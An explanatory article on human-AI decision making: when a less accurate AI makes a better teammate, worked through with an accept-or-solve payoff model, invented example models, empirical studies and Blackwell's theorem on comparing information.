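# When a less accurate AI makes a better teammate: the decision-theoretic conditions

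## Why the accuracy of an AI is not the value of the team

In AI-advised decision making, an AI recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Doctors use software this way to predict illness, judges to predict new offenses, and loan officers to predict defaults. Anyone who decides what to do with a chatbot's reply is in much the same position. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor deciding whether to place a patient in a special and costly outpatient program. A classifier predicts whether the patient will be back in hospital within 30 days, and the doctor either trusts that prediction or overrides it.

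A person working with an AI can accept its answer, spend some effort checking it, or do the task herself. Accepting the answer takes no effort but lets the AI's errors through. Both errors and effort reduce the team's value, so the most accurate AI does not always give the best result with a person.

Standalone accuracy, which benchmarks usually report, is the share of cases an AI gets right when nobody reviews its answers. Team utility is the average value of the final decisions, minus penalties for errors and human effort. The two can diverge because an answer the person discards still counts toward standalone accuracy but adds nothing to team utility.

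The solving cost is the time or effort a person needs to do the task alone, and the checking cost is the time or effort needed to verify an existing answer. A sudoku takes perhaps half an hour to solve and a minute to check. But a doctor may have to repeat most of an examination to verify a diagnosis, so checking saves her little effort. The error penalty is the loss from a wrong final decision, on a scale where a right one is worth 1. It is close to zero for a bad film recommendation and many times greater than 1 for a missed tumor.

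The person also needs a rule for deciding when to take the AI's answer, called her acceptance policy. "Accept whenever the stated confidence is above 90%" is one such policy, and "never accept its advice on children's doses" is another. In the simplest setting, she either accepts the AI's answer or does the task alone, so the policy divides the cases into an accept region and a solve region. An inversion occurs when the model with lower standalone accuracy gives higher team utility.

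### An inversion, counted case by case

Suppose a right decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. For each case, a person either accepts the AI's answer without checking it or solves the case herself. She is always right when she works alone, but doing so subtracts 0.5, so each case she solves is worth 0.5. These payoffs match an illustration in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), where λ is the deduction for solving and β is the penalty for an error. The two models below are invented.

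Model M1 is right in 80% of all cases, and nothing about its answers shows which are wrong. Model M2 is right in 95% of one half of the cases and 50% of the other half, and it labels each answer to show which half the case belongs to. Over 200 cases, M1 gets 160 right and M2 gets 145, or 72.5%, so M1 would rank well above M2 on a leaderboard of standalone accuracy.

With M1, the person faces the same choice every time. Accepting an answer that is right 80% of the time earns her 0.60 on average, more than the 0.50 she gets by working alone, so she accepts all 200. With M2, she can treat the halves differently. In the strong half, accepting earns 0.90 per case. In the weak half, the AI's answers are no better than a coin toss, so accepting them earns nothing on average and she does better solving those cases herself.

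| Over 200 cases | With M1 | With M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the person accepts | 200 | 100 |
| Right answers among them | 160 | 95 |
| Wrong answers among them | 40 | 5 |
| Cases the person solves, all correctly | 0 | 100 |
| Cost of her effort | 0 | 50 |
| Total value | 160 − 40 = 120 | 95 − 5 + 100 − 50 = 140 |
| Team utility (value per case) | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The team does better with M2, the less accurate model. The person works harder with M2, but 195 of her 200 final decisions are right, compared with 160 with M1, and under these payoffs the improvement is worth the extra effort. M1 would need a standalone accuracy of 85% to match M2's team score of 140, since 170 right answers and 30 wrong ones also give 140.

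M2's poor score comes almost entirely from cases in which nobody uses its answers. If a developer improved M2's accuracy in the weak half from 50% to 65%, its standalone accuracy would rise to 80%, the same as M1's, but the team would gain nothing. Accepting an answer that is 65% likely to be right has an expected payoff of 0.30, compared with 0.50 when the person decides on her own, so she would still ignore M2 in those cases. With these payoffs, accepting an answer is worthwhile only when it is at least 75% likely to be right.

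The result depends on whether the person uses the labels and on the solving cost. If she ignores the labels and accepts everything from M2, she makes 145 right decisions and 55 wrong ones, for a utility of 0.45. That is worse than with M1 or with no AI. If she uses the labels but the solving cost is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the weak half yields only 0.20 per case, the team's utility with M2 falls to 0.55, and M1 is the better teammate.

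### Beating both members, and erring on different cases

An inversion is easily confused with synergy, the better-known case in which a person and an AI together do better than either of them alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments to look for synergy. On average, the teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23.

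Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in newer experiments with generative AI, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of people alone or AI alone. The loss is based on the 171 effect sizes, out of 1,955, for which the experimenters had also measured the AI alone. The 2024 average may be too pessimistic. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind it and found only 10 in which experimenters told participants the right answer after each case. Results tended to be better in those 10, but the difference is tentative, and none of their experiments directly compared feedback with no feedback.

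These figures don't show whether inversions happen, because they compare a team with its own members, whereas an inversion compares two teams made up of the same person and different AIs. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, define synergy as a team being more accurate than both the AI and the person. In the worked example, no team can meet this definition, because the person alone is always right. The team with M2 is 97.5% accurate, so it has no synergy in this sense, but the inversion still occurs. Measured by utility instead of accuracy, the same team does beat both members, with 0.70 against 0.50 for the person alone and 0.45 for M2 without review.

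Synergy can also appear in experiments that did not test for an inversion. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people sorted images of birds. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, the people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. The team clearly did better than either alone, but the result leaves open whether a stronger or a weaker AI would have helped those people more. The same experimenters also had people pick out fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI that was also 73% accurate. People alone were right 55% of the time and the team 69%, which is less than the AI alone.

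A related claim is that people and AIs err on different cases, so each can make up for the other's mistakes. There is good evidence for this in medicine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and machines on over 2,100 realistic case descriptions. Mixed groups were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because their errors differed systematically and canceled out. Theoretical work on synergy builds on the same idea. Campagner and colleagues show that synergy depends on either party's ability to identify and correct the other's errors, and *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) gives bounds that involve the correlation between the two sets of errors.

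An inversion can occur without the AI correcting any of the person's mistakes. The person in the worked example makes no errors, so M2 is useful only because it saves her effort in the half where she can safely rely on it. Where people do make mistakes, a weaker AI that happens to be right in exactly those cases can be the better teammate. Different errors then cause the inversion, but this is one of several ways it can arise.

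### Where the question came from

The question in this form goes back to a group at the University of Washington and Microsoft Research. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues argued that a person can only use an AI well if she knows when it errs, and they proposed that developers consider more than accuracy when they select a model. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), the group showed how a software update can make an AI more accurate overall and still hurt the team, if the new version fails on cases where users have learned to trust the old one. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* then posed the question formally and compared it to tennis, where the best-ranked player is not necessarily the best doubles partner. Bansal and colleagues first answered their title with "No", but the abstract of the conference version (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues,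 2021) says "not necessarily", which is more accurate because the most accurate model often is the best teammate. In his dissertation, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, Bansal (2021) contrasted this work with what he called the dominant development practice of deploying the most accurate autonomous AI and expecting it to assist users best.

A model's lead on a benchmark can shrink when people use it, which matters to anyone who chooses a model by its benchmark score. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) took 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, and paid participants to answer them by chatting with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. When the models answered alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate on average. Its lead shrank to 9 points when participants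 could use the chatbot right away, and to 5 when they first tried the question themselves.

Chang and colleagues attribute the change to two opposing effects. Users lowered accuracy by introducing ambiguity that is absent when a model receives the full text of a question. They also sometimes caught mistakes in the AI's reasoning, and the weaker model made more mistakes for them to catch. On individual questions, the AI's accuracy when working alone was a poor predictor of accuracy with a user. The correlation between the two was about 0.45, but it would have been at least 0.88 if they had differed only because of sampling noise.

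The stronger model stayed ahead, so this is not an inversion, but a large lead on a benchmark can be worth much less in use, and a smaller lead might disappear. The more recent *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) comes closer to an inversion. It describes a system that switches between an AI specialized in agreeing with the person, which builds trust, and one specialized in correcting her errors. Each is less accurate than a standard model trained for accuracy, yet the system raised team accuracy by up to 9% over that model. Some of the gain presumably comes from the switching, so this is not a clean case of a single weaker model outdoing a stronger one.

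### What an inversion depends on

Whether an inversion can occur depends on properties of the AI, the task and the person. The most basic property is how informative the AI's output is. If the less accurate AI's output is just a noisier version of the more accurate AI's output, a person who makes the best use of advice cannot gain by switching to it. This does not apply to M2, because its labels carry information missing from M1's output. Such labels are a crude form of confidence, and their value depends on calibration (whether answers given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time) and confidence separation (how well the confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones).

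An AI without usable confidence scores can still be a good teammate if its errors follow a pattern that people can learn. A system that fails only on older patients with high blood pressure is easier to work with than one that fails slightly less often but could fail on any patient. A model that makes more mistakes may also make less serious ones.

The team's value also depends on how much effort it takes to check the AI and how much checking people do. Campagner and colleagues analyzed seven clinical case studies and found what they call a "dominance trap," in which a person working with a much stronger AI may stop correcting it, and the team loses the benefit of that person's judgment.

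People may also give advice the wrong weight. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models a worker who treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own when the two overlap, and so counts the shared part twice. If the overlap is large enough, a more capable AI only gives her more evidence to double-count, and the team can become less accurate as the AI improves. If she combines the evidence correctly, the team in this model is always at least as accurate as she or the AI would be alone.

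## The accept-or-solve model and its exact condition

In the worked example, accepting the AI's answer was worthwhile only if it was at least 75% likely to be right. That cutoff follows from a small model of teamwork in *Optimizing AI for Teamwork* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), which was published the next year as *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* The model leaves out much of what people do with advice, but it is simple enough to give an exact condition for an inversion.

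### The payoff table and the threshold

The payoffs are the same as in the worked example, except that the error penalty β replaces the loss of 1 and the solving cost λ replaces the 0.5.

| | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

The table contains three of the model's five assumptions: the person can only accept or solve, mistakes carry a penalty, and solving takes effort while accepting takes none. Bansal and colleagues also assume that she is equally accurate on every case, with probability a of being right when she works alone. Finally, they assume that she is rational, meaning that she picks the option with the higher expected payoff and takes the AI's stated confidence as the true probability that its answer is right.

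Suppose an answer is right with probability x. Accepting it earns 1 with probability x and loses β otherwise, so its expected payoff is

x − (1 − x)β = (1+β)x − β.

Solving the case earns the same kind of gamble with a in place of x, minus the effort:

(1+β)a − β − λ.

Accepting is at least as good when (1+β)x − β ≥ (1+β)a − β − λ. The −β on each side cancels, and dividing by 1+β leaves

x ≥ a − λ/(1+β) = c.

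This is the acceptance threshold c. A right decision is worth 1+β more than a wrong one, so λ/(1+β) is how much accuracy the person would give up to avoid solving the problem herself. If λ were 0, she would accept only answers at least as reliable as her own. With a = 1, β = 1 and λ = 0.5, c is 0.75, as in the worked example. Raising the error penalty β to 9 raises c to 0.95, while lowering her accuracy a to 0.8 (with β back at 1) reduces it to 0.55. Bansal and colleagues assume β is at least 1, but the derivation doesn't require this, so the threshold applies to low-stakes decisions such as film recommendations as well as high-stakes ones such as diagnosing tumors.

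The rule is much older than the study of human-AI teams. In 1970 Chow worked out when a classifier should abstain if abstaining carries a fixed penalty. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) presents the rule as abstaining whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds that penalty. In the accept-or-solve model, the penalty is the person's effort plus the expected loss from her own mistakes. The main difference is that Chow's classifier applies the rule itself, whereas in AI-advised decision making the person decides when to ignore the AI.

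### What the AI adds to the person's own work

Now take a whole set of cases. The person accepts the AI's answer in a share q of them, and the AI is right in a share p of those. Team utility is then

q[(1+β)p − β] + (1 − q)[(1+β)a − β − λ].

The second bracket is what she would earn per case by solving everything alone. Separating it out gives

team utility = (value of solving everything alone) + (1+β)·q·(p − c).

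The last term is the AI's whole contribution, and it depends on how many answers the person accepts and how far the accuracy of those answers exceeds the threshold. For M1 the formula gives 0.50 + 2 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.60, and for M2 it gives 0.50 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.70, which agrees with the count over 200 cases.

The formula does not include the AI's accuracy in the solve region, so a model can become less accurate there without hurting the team, as long as the person still solves those cases herself. Franc and colleagues similarly observe that when classifiers may decline to answer, their predictions in the rejected cases "can be arbitrary".

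The formula holds even if the person is not rational or the AI's confidence is misleading, because q and p measure only what she accepted and how often it was right. A bad acceptance policy makes the last term negative if the answers she accepts are right less often than c, and she would then do better without the AI.

### The inversion condition

Let r be the AI's accuracy in the solve region, so that its standalone accuracy is qp + (1 − q)r. Model 2 is less accurate than model 1 but a better teammate when both of these hold:

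q₂p₂ + (1 − q₂)r₂ < q₁p₁ + (1 − q₁)r₁

q₂(p₂ − c) > q₁(p₁ − c)

The top line compares standalone accuracy and the bottom line compares team utility, in which r plays no part.

A figure by Bansal and colleagues shows how a less accurate classifier can make a better teammate. In it, two classifiers each use a straight line to separate two classes of points. The more accurate one gets two groups of points, A and B, right, but its line runs so close to A that its confidence there is low and the person has to solve those cases. The less accurate one gets B wrong, but its line is farther from A, so the person can accept its answers on A.

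An example with invented numbers shows how this satisfies the two inequalities. Suppose A and B each make up 20% of cases, both classifiers are right and confident on the other 60%, and B stays in the solve region under either classifier. Keep c at 0.75. The more accurate classifier is right on every case, but the person accepts only 60% of its answers, so q(p − c) is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. The less accurate classifier is right on 80% of cases, and the person accepts exactly those answers, so q(p − c) is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. Switching to the less accurate classifier raises team utility from 0.80 to 0.90, although standalone accuracy falls by 20 points. If that classifier were confidently wrong about B, the person would accept those errors too, and team utility would fall to 0.60.

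In the figure, the less accurate model is the better teammate because the person can accept more of its answers. M2 is the better teammate even though she accepts only half as many answers from it as from M1, because the answers she accepts clear the threshold by 20 points instead of 5.

A developer would prefer a classifier that is confident on A and also right about B, which is impossible in the figure only because the boundary has to be a straight line. Franc and colleagues prove that a classifier that always picks the best answer given the true probabilities is optimal whether or not it may decline cases. A developer with no limits on the form of the model or the amount of data would therefore never need to give up accuracy to help the team. Real models have such limits, and someone choosing between two finished models cannot change their errors.

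### M1 and M2 as the solving cost changes

With a = 1 and β = 1, the threshold is c = 1 − λ/2. The person starts accepting M2's answers in its strong half at λ = 0.1, where c is 0.95. She starts accepting M1's answers only at λ = 0.4, where c is 0.80, and M2's answers in its weak half only at λ = 1.

| Solving cost λ | Threshold c | Person alone | With M1 | With M2 | Better teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
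| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | neither is used |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | M2 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | M2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | M2 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | tie |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | M1 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.45 | M1 |

M2 is the better teammate when λ is between 0.1 and 0.7, and its lead is largest at 0.4. Up to 0.4, M1 adds nothing even though it is right in 80% of cases, because the person can't tell which 80%. Above 0.7, M1 is the better teammate because solving is so burdensome that she would rather accept M1's errors than solve half the cases herself with M2.

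The ranking of the two models depends on a, β and λ only through c, and M2 wins whenever c lies between 0.65 and 0.95. The ranking can therefore change with the task or the user. With an error penalty of 9, M2 wins for λ between 0.5 and 3.5. If the penalty is 1 but the person is right only 90% of the time, M2 wins for any λ up to 0.5, even a very small one, because M2 is more reliable than the person on its strong half.

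### How much a rival can gain

If the person accepts every recommendation from a model with error rate e, team utility is 1 − (1+β)e. The maximum utility is 1, reached when every decision is right and the person does no work. Switching to another model can therefore raise team utility by at most (1+β)e, the error rate times the gap in utility between a right and a wrong decision. This limit is 2 × 0.2 = 0.40 for M1. It is 0.02 for a model that is right 99% of the time, so even a perfect model would barely improve on it.

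The maximum gain is even lower for an inversion, because the rival must be wrong more often than the model it replaces. At best, all the rival's errors fall in the solve region. The formula for team utility then gives a maximum gain of c(1+β)e, which is 0.30 for M1. M2 achieves a third of that, because many of its right answers also fall in the solve region and a few of its errors fall in the accept region.

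A larger penalty for errors raises the maximum possible gain over the accurate model. With a penalty of 49, another model could improve on the 99% accurate one by up to 0.50. But a rational person accepts everything only if e is at most 1 − c, so (1+β)e can never exceed λ + (1+β)(1 − a). For a person who makes no mistakes, this limit is λ, the utility deducted for solving a case. If the penalty rises enough to push (1+β)e past the limit, she stops accepting the accurate model's answers, and the comparison is with her working alone.

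### When the person is better at some cases than others

Doctors are not equally good at every diagnosis, so a can vary from case to case, and the threshold varies with it. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule in this form, with a separate cost of rejection for each case. The AI's contribution becomes (1+β) times the sum of x − c over the accepted cases, divided by the number of all cases. Its accuracy in the solve region still has no effect on this contribution.

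Whether the AI's accuracy is useful in a given case depends on how often the person gets that case right. Suppose λ/(1+β) is 0.1. If the person is right 95% of the time, the threshold is 0.85, and an answer that is 70% likely to be right is useless. If she is right 45% of the time, the threshold is 0.35, and the same answer is valuable.

In *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance* (2024), Mahmood, Lu and Yin tested the value of accuracy in such cases with live participants. They dropped the assumptions of uniform accuracy and rationality, and supposed instead that people take the AI's advice when they are unsure of their own judgment. The task was to sort images into five classes of familiar objects and five breeds of dog. In a pilot study, people working alone were right on 86% of the objects but only 46% of the dogs. One group then worked with an AI trained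 for accuracy, and the other with an AI trained to give more weight to images people tended to be unsure about.

| | AI alone: trained for accuracy | AI alone: trained for unsure cases | Team with the first AI | Team with the second AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images where people are confident | 85% | 64% | 81% | 85% |
| Images where people are unsure | 61% | 70% | 57% | 65% |
| All images | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

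This is an inversion measured on 130 people, at least in accuracy, since the experimenters did not penalize effort. The second AI was 21 points worse on the images where people were confident, yet the teams were no less accurate on them. The experimenters stopped training both AIs early, at about the accuracy of an unaided person, because full training would have made them extremely accurate on these images and left little room for an inversion. This limit is expected from the ceiling on gains.

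### When the confidence can't be taken at face value

If an AI overstates its confidence, the person accepts answers that fall below her threshold. If M2 had labeled its weak half as 90% reliable, the result would have been the same as when she ignores the labels. Bansal and colleagues call their acceptance policy dangerous in real settings because a model with a good record can still report high confidence when it fails in new conditions.

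They also suggest a way to apply the model when the system doesn't state its confidence. A user may learn from experience where the system fails, as a Tesla driver may learn to override Autopilot in sun glare or on certain roads. The user's accept region is then the set of cases in which she relies on the system based on her own mental model of it, and the formula for team utility applies to that region unchanged.

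Even calibrated AI confidence can be hard to use for a person who has her own opinion. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, note that if she decides by the AI's calibrated confidence alone, a simple threshold is optimal. They then prove that a threshold may not be optimal once she combines the AI's confidence with her own. In an invented example, an AI gives half of a doctor's patients a 60% chance of benefiting from a treatment and the other half 80%, and both figures are right on average. The doctor's own impression is that half the patients in each group are promising.

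| Share who benefit | AI's estimate: 60% | AI's estimate: 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor finds the patient promising | 90% | 70% |
| Doctor does not | 30% | 90% |

If treatment is worthwhile above a 75% chance, the doctor should treat a promising patient when the AI's estimate is 60% but not when it is 80%. A sensible doctor would not discover this rule, because it requires her to trust the treatment less as the AI's estimate rises. The rule arises because the estimates are calibrated over all patients but not among those she finds promising. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that calibrating the AI separately at each level of the person's confidence is enough to fix this, and their data from people doing four tasks suggest that people decide better when the AI's confidence is aligned with their own. The problem can't arise in the accept-or-solve model, because the person is equally accurate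 on every case and so has no impression worth combining with the AI's estimate.

### When people accept only some of the time

Real users don't switch from never accepting to always accepting at a precise threshold. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them $0.50. Average bids were $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. A risk-neutral bidder who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the observed rate would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Between one failure and five, the average bid fell by 6 cents, while the risk-neutral bid fell by 20. The participants had to write their own prompts and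 may have doubted their skill at it. That could explain why the bids were low, but it explains less well why they changed so little.

Bansal and colleagues propose a simple extension for such users, in which the person accepts with some probability below 1 above the threshold. This multiplies the AI's contribution by that probability. If she accepts half of what she should, M1 yields 0.55 and M2 yields 0.60, so the order stays the same. The order can change if people trust one model more than the other. If she accepts everything from M1 but only half of M2's strong answers, the two models tie. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) gives each case its own probability that the person will accept advice that contradicts her. The better advisor is then the one with the smaller loss on the cases where people would listen.

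A more serious complication is that acceptance may depend on how the AI performs in the solve region. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* models people who follow their own judgment where they are confident and notice whether the AI agrees with them there. The probability that they take its advice elsewhere equals the rate of agreement. Suppose this rule determines whether the person accepts M2's answers. In the weak half, M2 agrees with her (she is always right) half the time, so she accepts only half of its answers in the strong half and team utility falls to 0.60. Raising M2's accuracy in the weak half from 50% to 65% did not change team utility in the original example, but here it raises her acceptance rate to 65% and team utility to 0.63.

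It is uncertain how strong this effect is in practice. In the dog-breed experiment, the second AI was wrong far more often on images where people felt sure, and people still benefited from its advice on the other images. But each participant saw only 18 images, and distrust may take longer to build.

People can also do something between accepting and solving. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can accept an answer, then spend some effort looking for errors and redo the task if she finds one. The best policy still has distinct regimes (solve, accept, or accept and verify), and a small change in how well she spots errors can move her abruptly from one to another. Other people combine the AI's evidence with their own, as the worker in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* does, and then there is no accept region.

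### When the costs are unknown or someone else bears them

Applying the threshold requires weighing effort and errors on the same scale. Huang and colleagues' figures for one clinician reading chest X-rays show how much can depend on these weights. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of 38 cases. With an AI's output, the share was 39.5%, but each case took about a third less time. If time saved reduces the solving cost λ in proportion, the AI helped when λ was more than about 0.16 × (1+β) and hindered otherwise. With β = 1, the break-even λ is roughly 0.33.

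Often nobody can say how many minutes of a doctor's time it is worth spending to avoid missing a tumor. Franc and colleagues analyze two approaches that don't require this number. A hospital can set the highest tolerable error rate among accepted answers and then accept as many as possible, or set the share of answers to accept and then minimize the error rate. They prove that both approaches still lead to a policy with a threshold on the expected loss. Which model is better still depends on the limit. If a hospital tolerates 5% errors among accepted answers, it can use M2 for half its cases and M1 for none. If it tolerates 20%, it can use M1 for all its cases but M2 for only three quarters, made up of the half where M2 is strong and a random half of the rest.

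The assumption that accepting takes no effort matters less. If reading and entering the AI's answer takes some effort, the threshold uses λ minus that effort. With an effort of 0.1 per accepted answer, c rises from 0.75 to 0.80. M1 is then no better than working alone, while the team with M2 still earns 0.65.

Misjudging the error penalty can do far more damage. Bansal and colleagues warn that a team that underestimates this penalty may make serious mistakes even with a model built for teamwork. Suppose the person believes β is 1 when it is really 9. She uses a threshold of 0.75 instead of 0.95 and accepts everything from M1, for a team utility of −1.00. With M2, she uses the labels to accept only the strong half, and the team utility is 0.50, the same as if she had worked alone.

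The same thing happens if she knows the true penalty but her employer bears it. Huang and colleagues study workers who weigh their effort against their own share of the loss, although the institution loses more from each error than they do. A more capable AI can then lower the quality of the work, because delegating becomes the better choice for workers who are poor at spotting its errors.

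## When a more informative model can never make a worse teammate

M2 is the better teammate at moderate solving costs and M1 at high ones. In some other pairs, one model is at least as good for every person who makes the best use of it, whatever their solving costs. The statistician David Blackwell found the condition for this in the early 1950s while comparing experiments. His theorem also covers AI models, because a model's output, like an experiment's result, is evidence about something the person doesn't know.

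### Blackwell's theorem

Suppose a doctor must act without knowing whether a tumor is malignant, and can choose between two tests. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) used a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, in which one test is more informative than the other if, in every decision problem, it lets her achieve any expected losses she could achieve with the other. A decision problem can have any set of actions and any losses attached to them, so nobody could check the definition case by case.

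Blackwell connected it to a condition that is easier to check. Test A is more informative than test B if adding random noise to A's results gives results with the same probabilities as B's, whether or not the tumor is malignant. A doctor who has A could add the noise herself and act as she would have acted on B, so she can do at least as well with A as with B. The converse is harder to prove, and in 1951 Blackwell proved it only for questions with two possible answers. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) proved the general case, including experiments with infinitely many possible outcomes. So if B is not a noisy version of A, there is some decision problem in which B is the better test.

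Suppose someone reverses one in six of M1's yes-or-no answers at random. Its standalone accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. A person who makes the best use of advice cannot gain by switching to this noisy version, whatever her accuracy, her solving cost or the error penalty.

### Why the theorem holds for accepting and solving

In the accept-or-solve model, a rational person facing an answer that is right with probability x earns

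V(x) = max{(1+β)x − β, (1+β)a − β − λ}.

Accepting gives the expression on the left, which rises with x, and solving gives the one on the right, which is constant. V is therefore flat up to the threshold c and then rises in a straight line. This makes V convex, meaning the average of V at two points is never less than V at their average.

More detailed information replaces one probability with several that have the same average. Suppose M1's developer correctly labels half its answers "95% reliable" and the other half "65% reliable", and changes nothing else. With β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the person earns V(0.80) = 0.60 per case without the labels. With them, she accepts the 95% answers, earning V(0.95) = 0.90 per case, and solves the other cases herself, earning V(0.65) = 0.50, for an average of 0.70. At λ = 0.9 she would accept both halves and still average 0.60, so the labels would make no difference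 to her earnings.

The same reasoning applies to choices with more than two options, because the maximum of any number of straight lines is also convex. Blackwell proved that one experiment is more informative than another exactly when it gives at least as high an average for every convex function of the resulting probabilities.

### Why accuracy ranks models differently

Standalone accuracy is a single number, so it can rank any two models, but Blackwell's order leaves many pairs unranked, including M1 and M2. M2 is better when the threshold is between 0.65 and 0.95, and M1 is better when it is lower, so neither model is a noisy version of the other.

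When two models give answers without labels, it can also be that neither is more informative than the other. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, shows that when signals have two outputs, the more informative one moves the probability of the fact further in both directions. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are sick. Model A flags all the sick patients and 40% of the healthy ones, while model B flags 70% of the sick and none of the healthy. A's output leaves the chance of illness at either 0% or 71%, and B's at either 23% or 100%. Neither model is more informative, because A moves the probability further down and B moves it further up. B is more accurate, at 85% against 80%, but only A can rule out the illness.

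A model that is more informative in Blackwell's sense must be at least as accurate, provided it always gives the answer that its evidence makes most probable. This follows because the decision problems covered by Blackwell's theorem include that of a person who can't solve any cases and has to accept every answer, and her success rate is the model's standalone accuracy. Since M1 is more accurate than M2, M2 can't be more informative than M1, but M1 isn't necessarily more informative than M2.

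### The model that is best for everyone

Of all the models that could be built on the same inputs, such as a scan and a patient's record, one reports the true probability of every possible answer given those inputs. Any other model computes its output from the inputs, perhaps with some randomness, so its output can't contain more information than they do. Blackwell also proved that replacing a result with the probabilities it implies loses nothing of value for decisions. The model that reports true probabilities is therefore at least as informative as all the others, and it is the best teammate for every a, β and λ.

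If a model reports the true probability of each answer given its inputs, its most probable answer is also the most accurate one anyone could give from those inputs. Accuracy and team utility can therefore conflict only if something limits the model. Besides the limits on form and data discussed earlier, the model may be limited in what it can communicate. For example, a system may compute good probabilities but show the person only an answer.

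Two finished models may also use different inputs, and then neither has to be a noisy version of the other.

### What the person already knows

Blackwell's order compares models by their output alone, but a doctor also has her own evidence from seeing the patient. Blackwell proved that the ranking still holds if her evidence is independent of the models' outputs given the true answer. Without this independence, the ranking can fail. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two random bits, in which the right answer is "yes" if the bits differ. Neither bit alone helps predict the answer, but together they determine it. If a person already knows one bit, a model that outputs the other makes her right every time, even though the model's output alone is no better than a coin toss. A model that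 is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the bits, would be less useful to her.

*Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) gives the condition under which one signal is more valuable than another whatever else the person knows. Each output of the better signal must either reveal the true answer or be a more detailed version of the other signal's output. M1 with labels meets this condition relative to M1 without labels, because it gives the same answers and adds the labels. A separately built model with the same accuracy in each half does not, because its errors may fall on different cases. Adding information to a model that people already use is therefore safer than replacing it with one with better statistics.

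The condition is strict because it covers any private knowledge the person might have. In the narrower model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person who correctly accounts for the overlap between the AI's evidence and her own always gains from a more capable AI. She gains less if the overlap is large or if she is already an expert.

### Three ways an inversion can arise

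A more accurate model cannot make a worse teammate than a less accurate one if three conditions hold. First, the person's total information with the more accurate model is at least as good, in Blackwell's sense, as it is with the less accurate one. Second, she judges the probabilities correctly and acts on them. Third, her payoff is the same as the team's.

The inversion between M1 and M2 arises because neither model is more informative than the other for every decision. The less accurate model offers something the other lacks, such as more useful confidence, more predictable errors or less harmful ones. Even an ideal user would therefore choose it under some loss functions.

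**More information can hurt when the person misjudges the advice.** Suppose λ is 0.8, so the threshold for accepting advice is 0.60, and the person is too skeptical and treats every reliability figure as halfway between its true value and 50%. Without the new labels, she thinks M1 is 65% reliable, accepts all its advice and earns 0.60 per case. With the labels, she treats 95% as 72.5% and 65% as 57.5%, so she solves the weak half herself. She earns 0.20 per case on that half, where accepting would have earned 0.30, and team utility falls to 0.55.

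Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, gives an example of the same kind, and another in which overreaction makes evidence worse than none. In the second, a person can take a gamble that pays 20 if it succeeds and costs 30 if it fails, so it is worthwhile only above a 60% chance of success. She starts at 50% and declines. Evidence then raises the true chance to about 56%, but she takes it to be 62.5%, accepts the gamble and loses about 1.9 on average. Whitmeyer considers people who distort the correct probability in a consistent way, whatever evidence it came from. He proves that more information can sometimes help such people and never hurt them only if they follow Bayes' law, the standard rule for updating probabilities. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that for people who don't update by Bayes' law, such as those who count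 overlapping evidence twice, the ranking by noise generally matches no ranking by usefulness.

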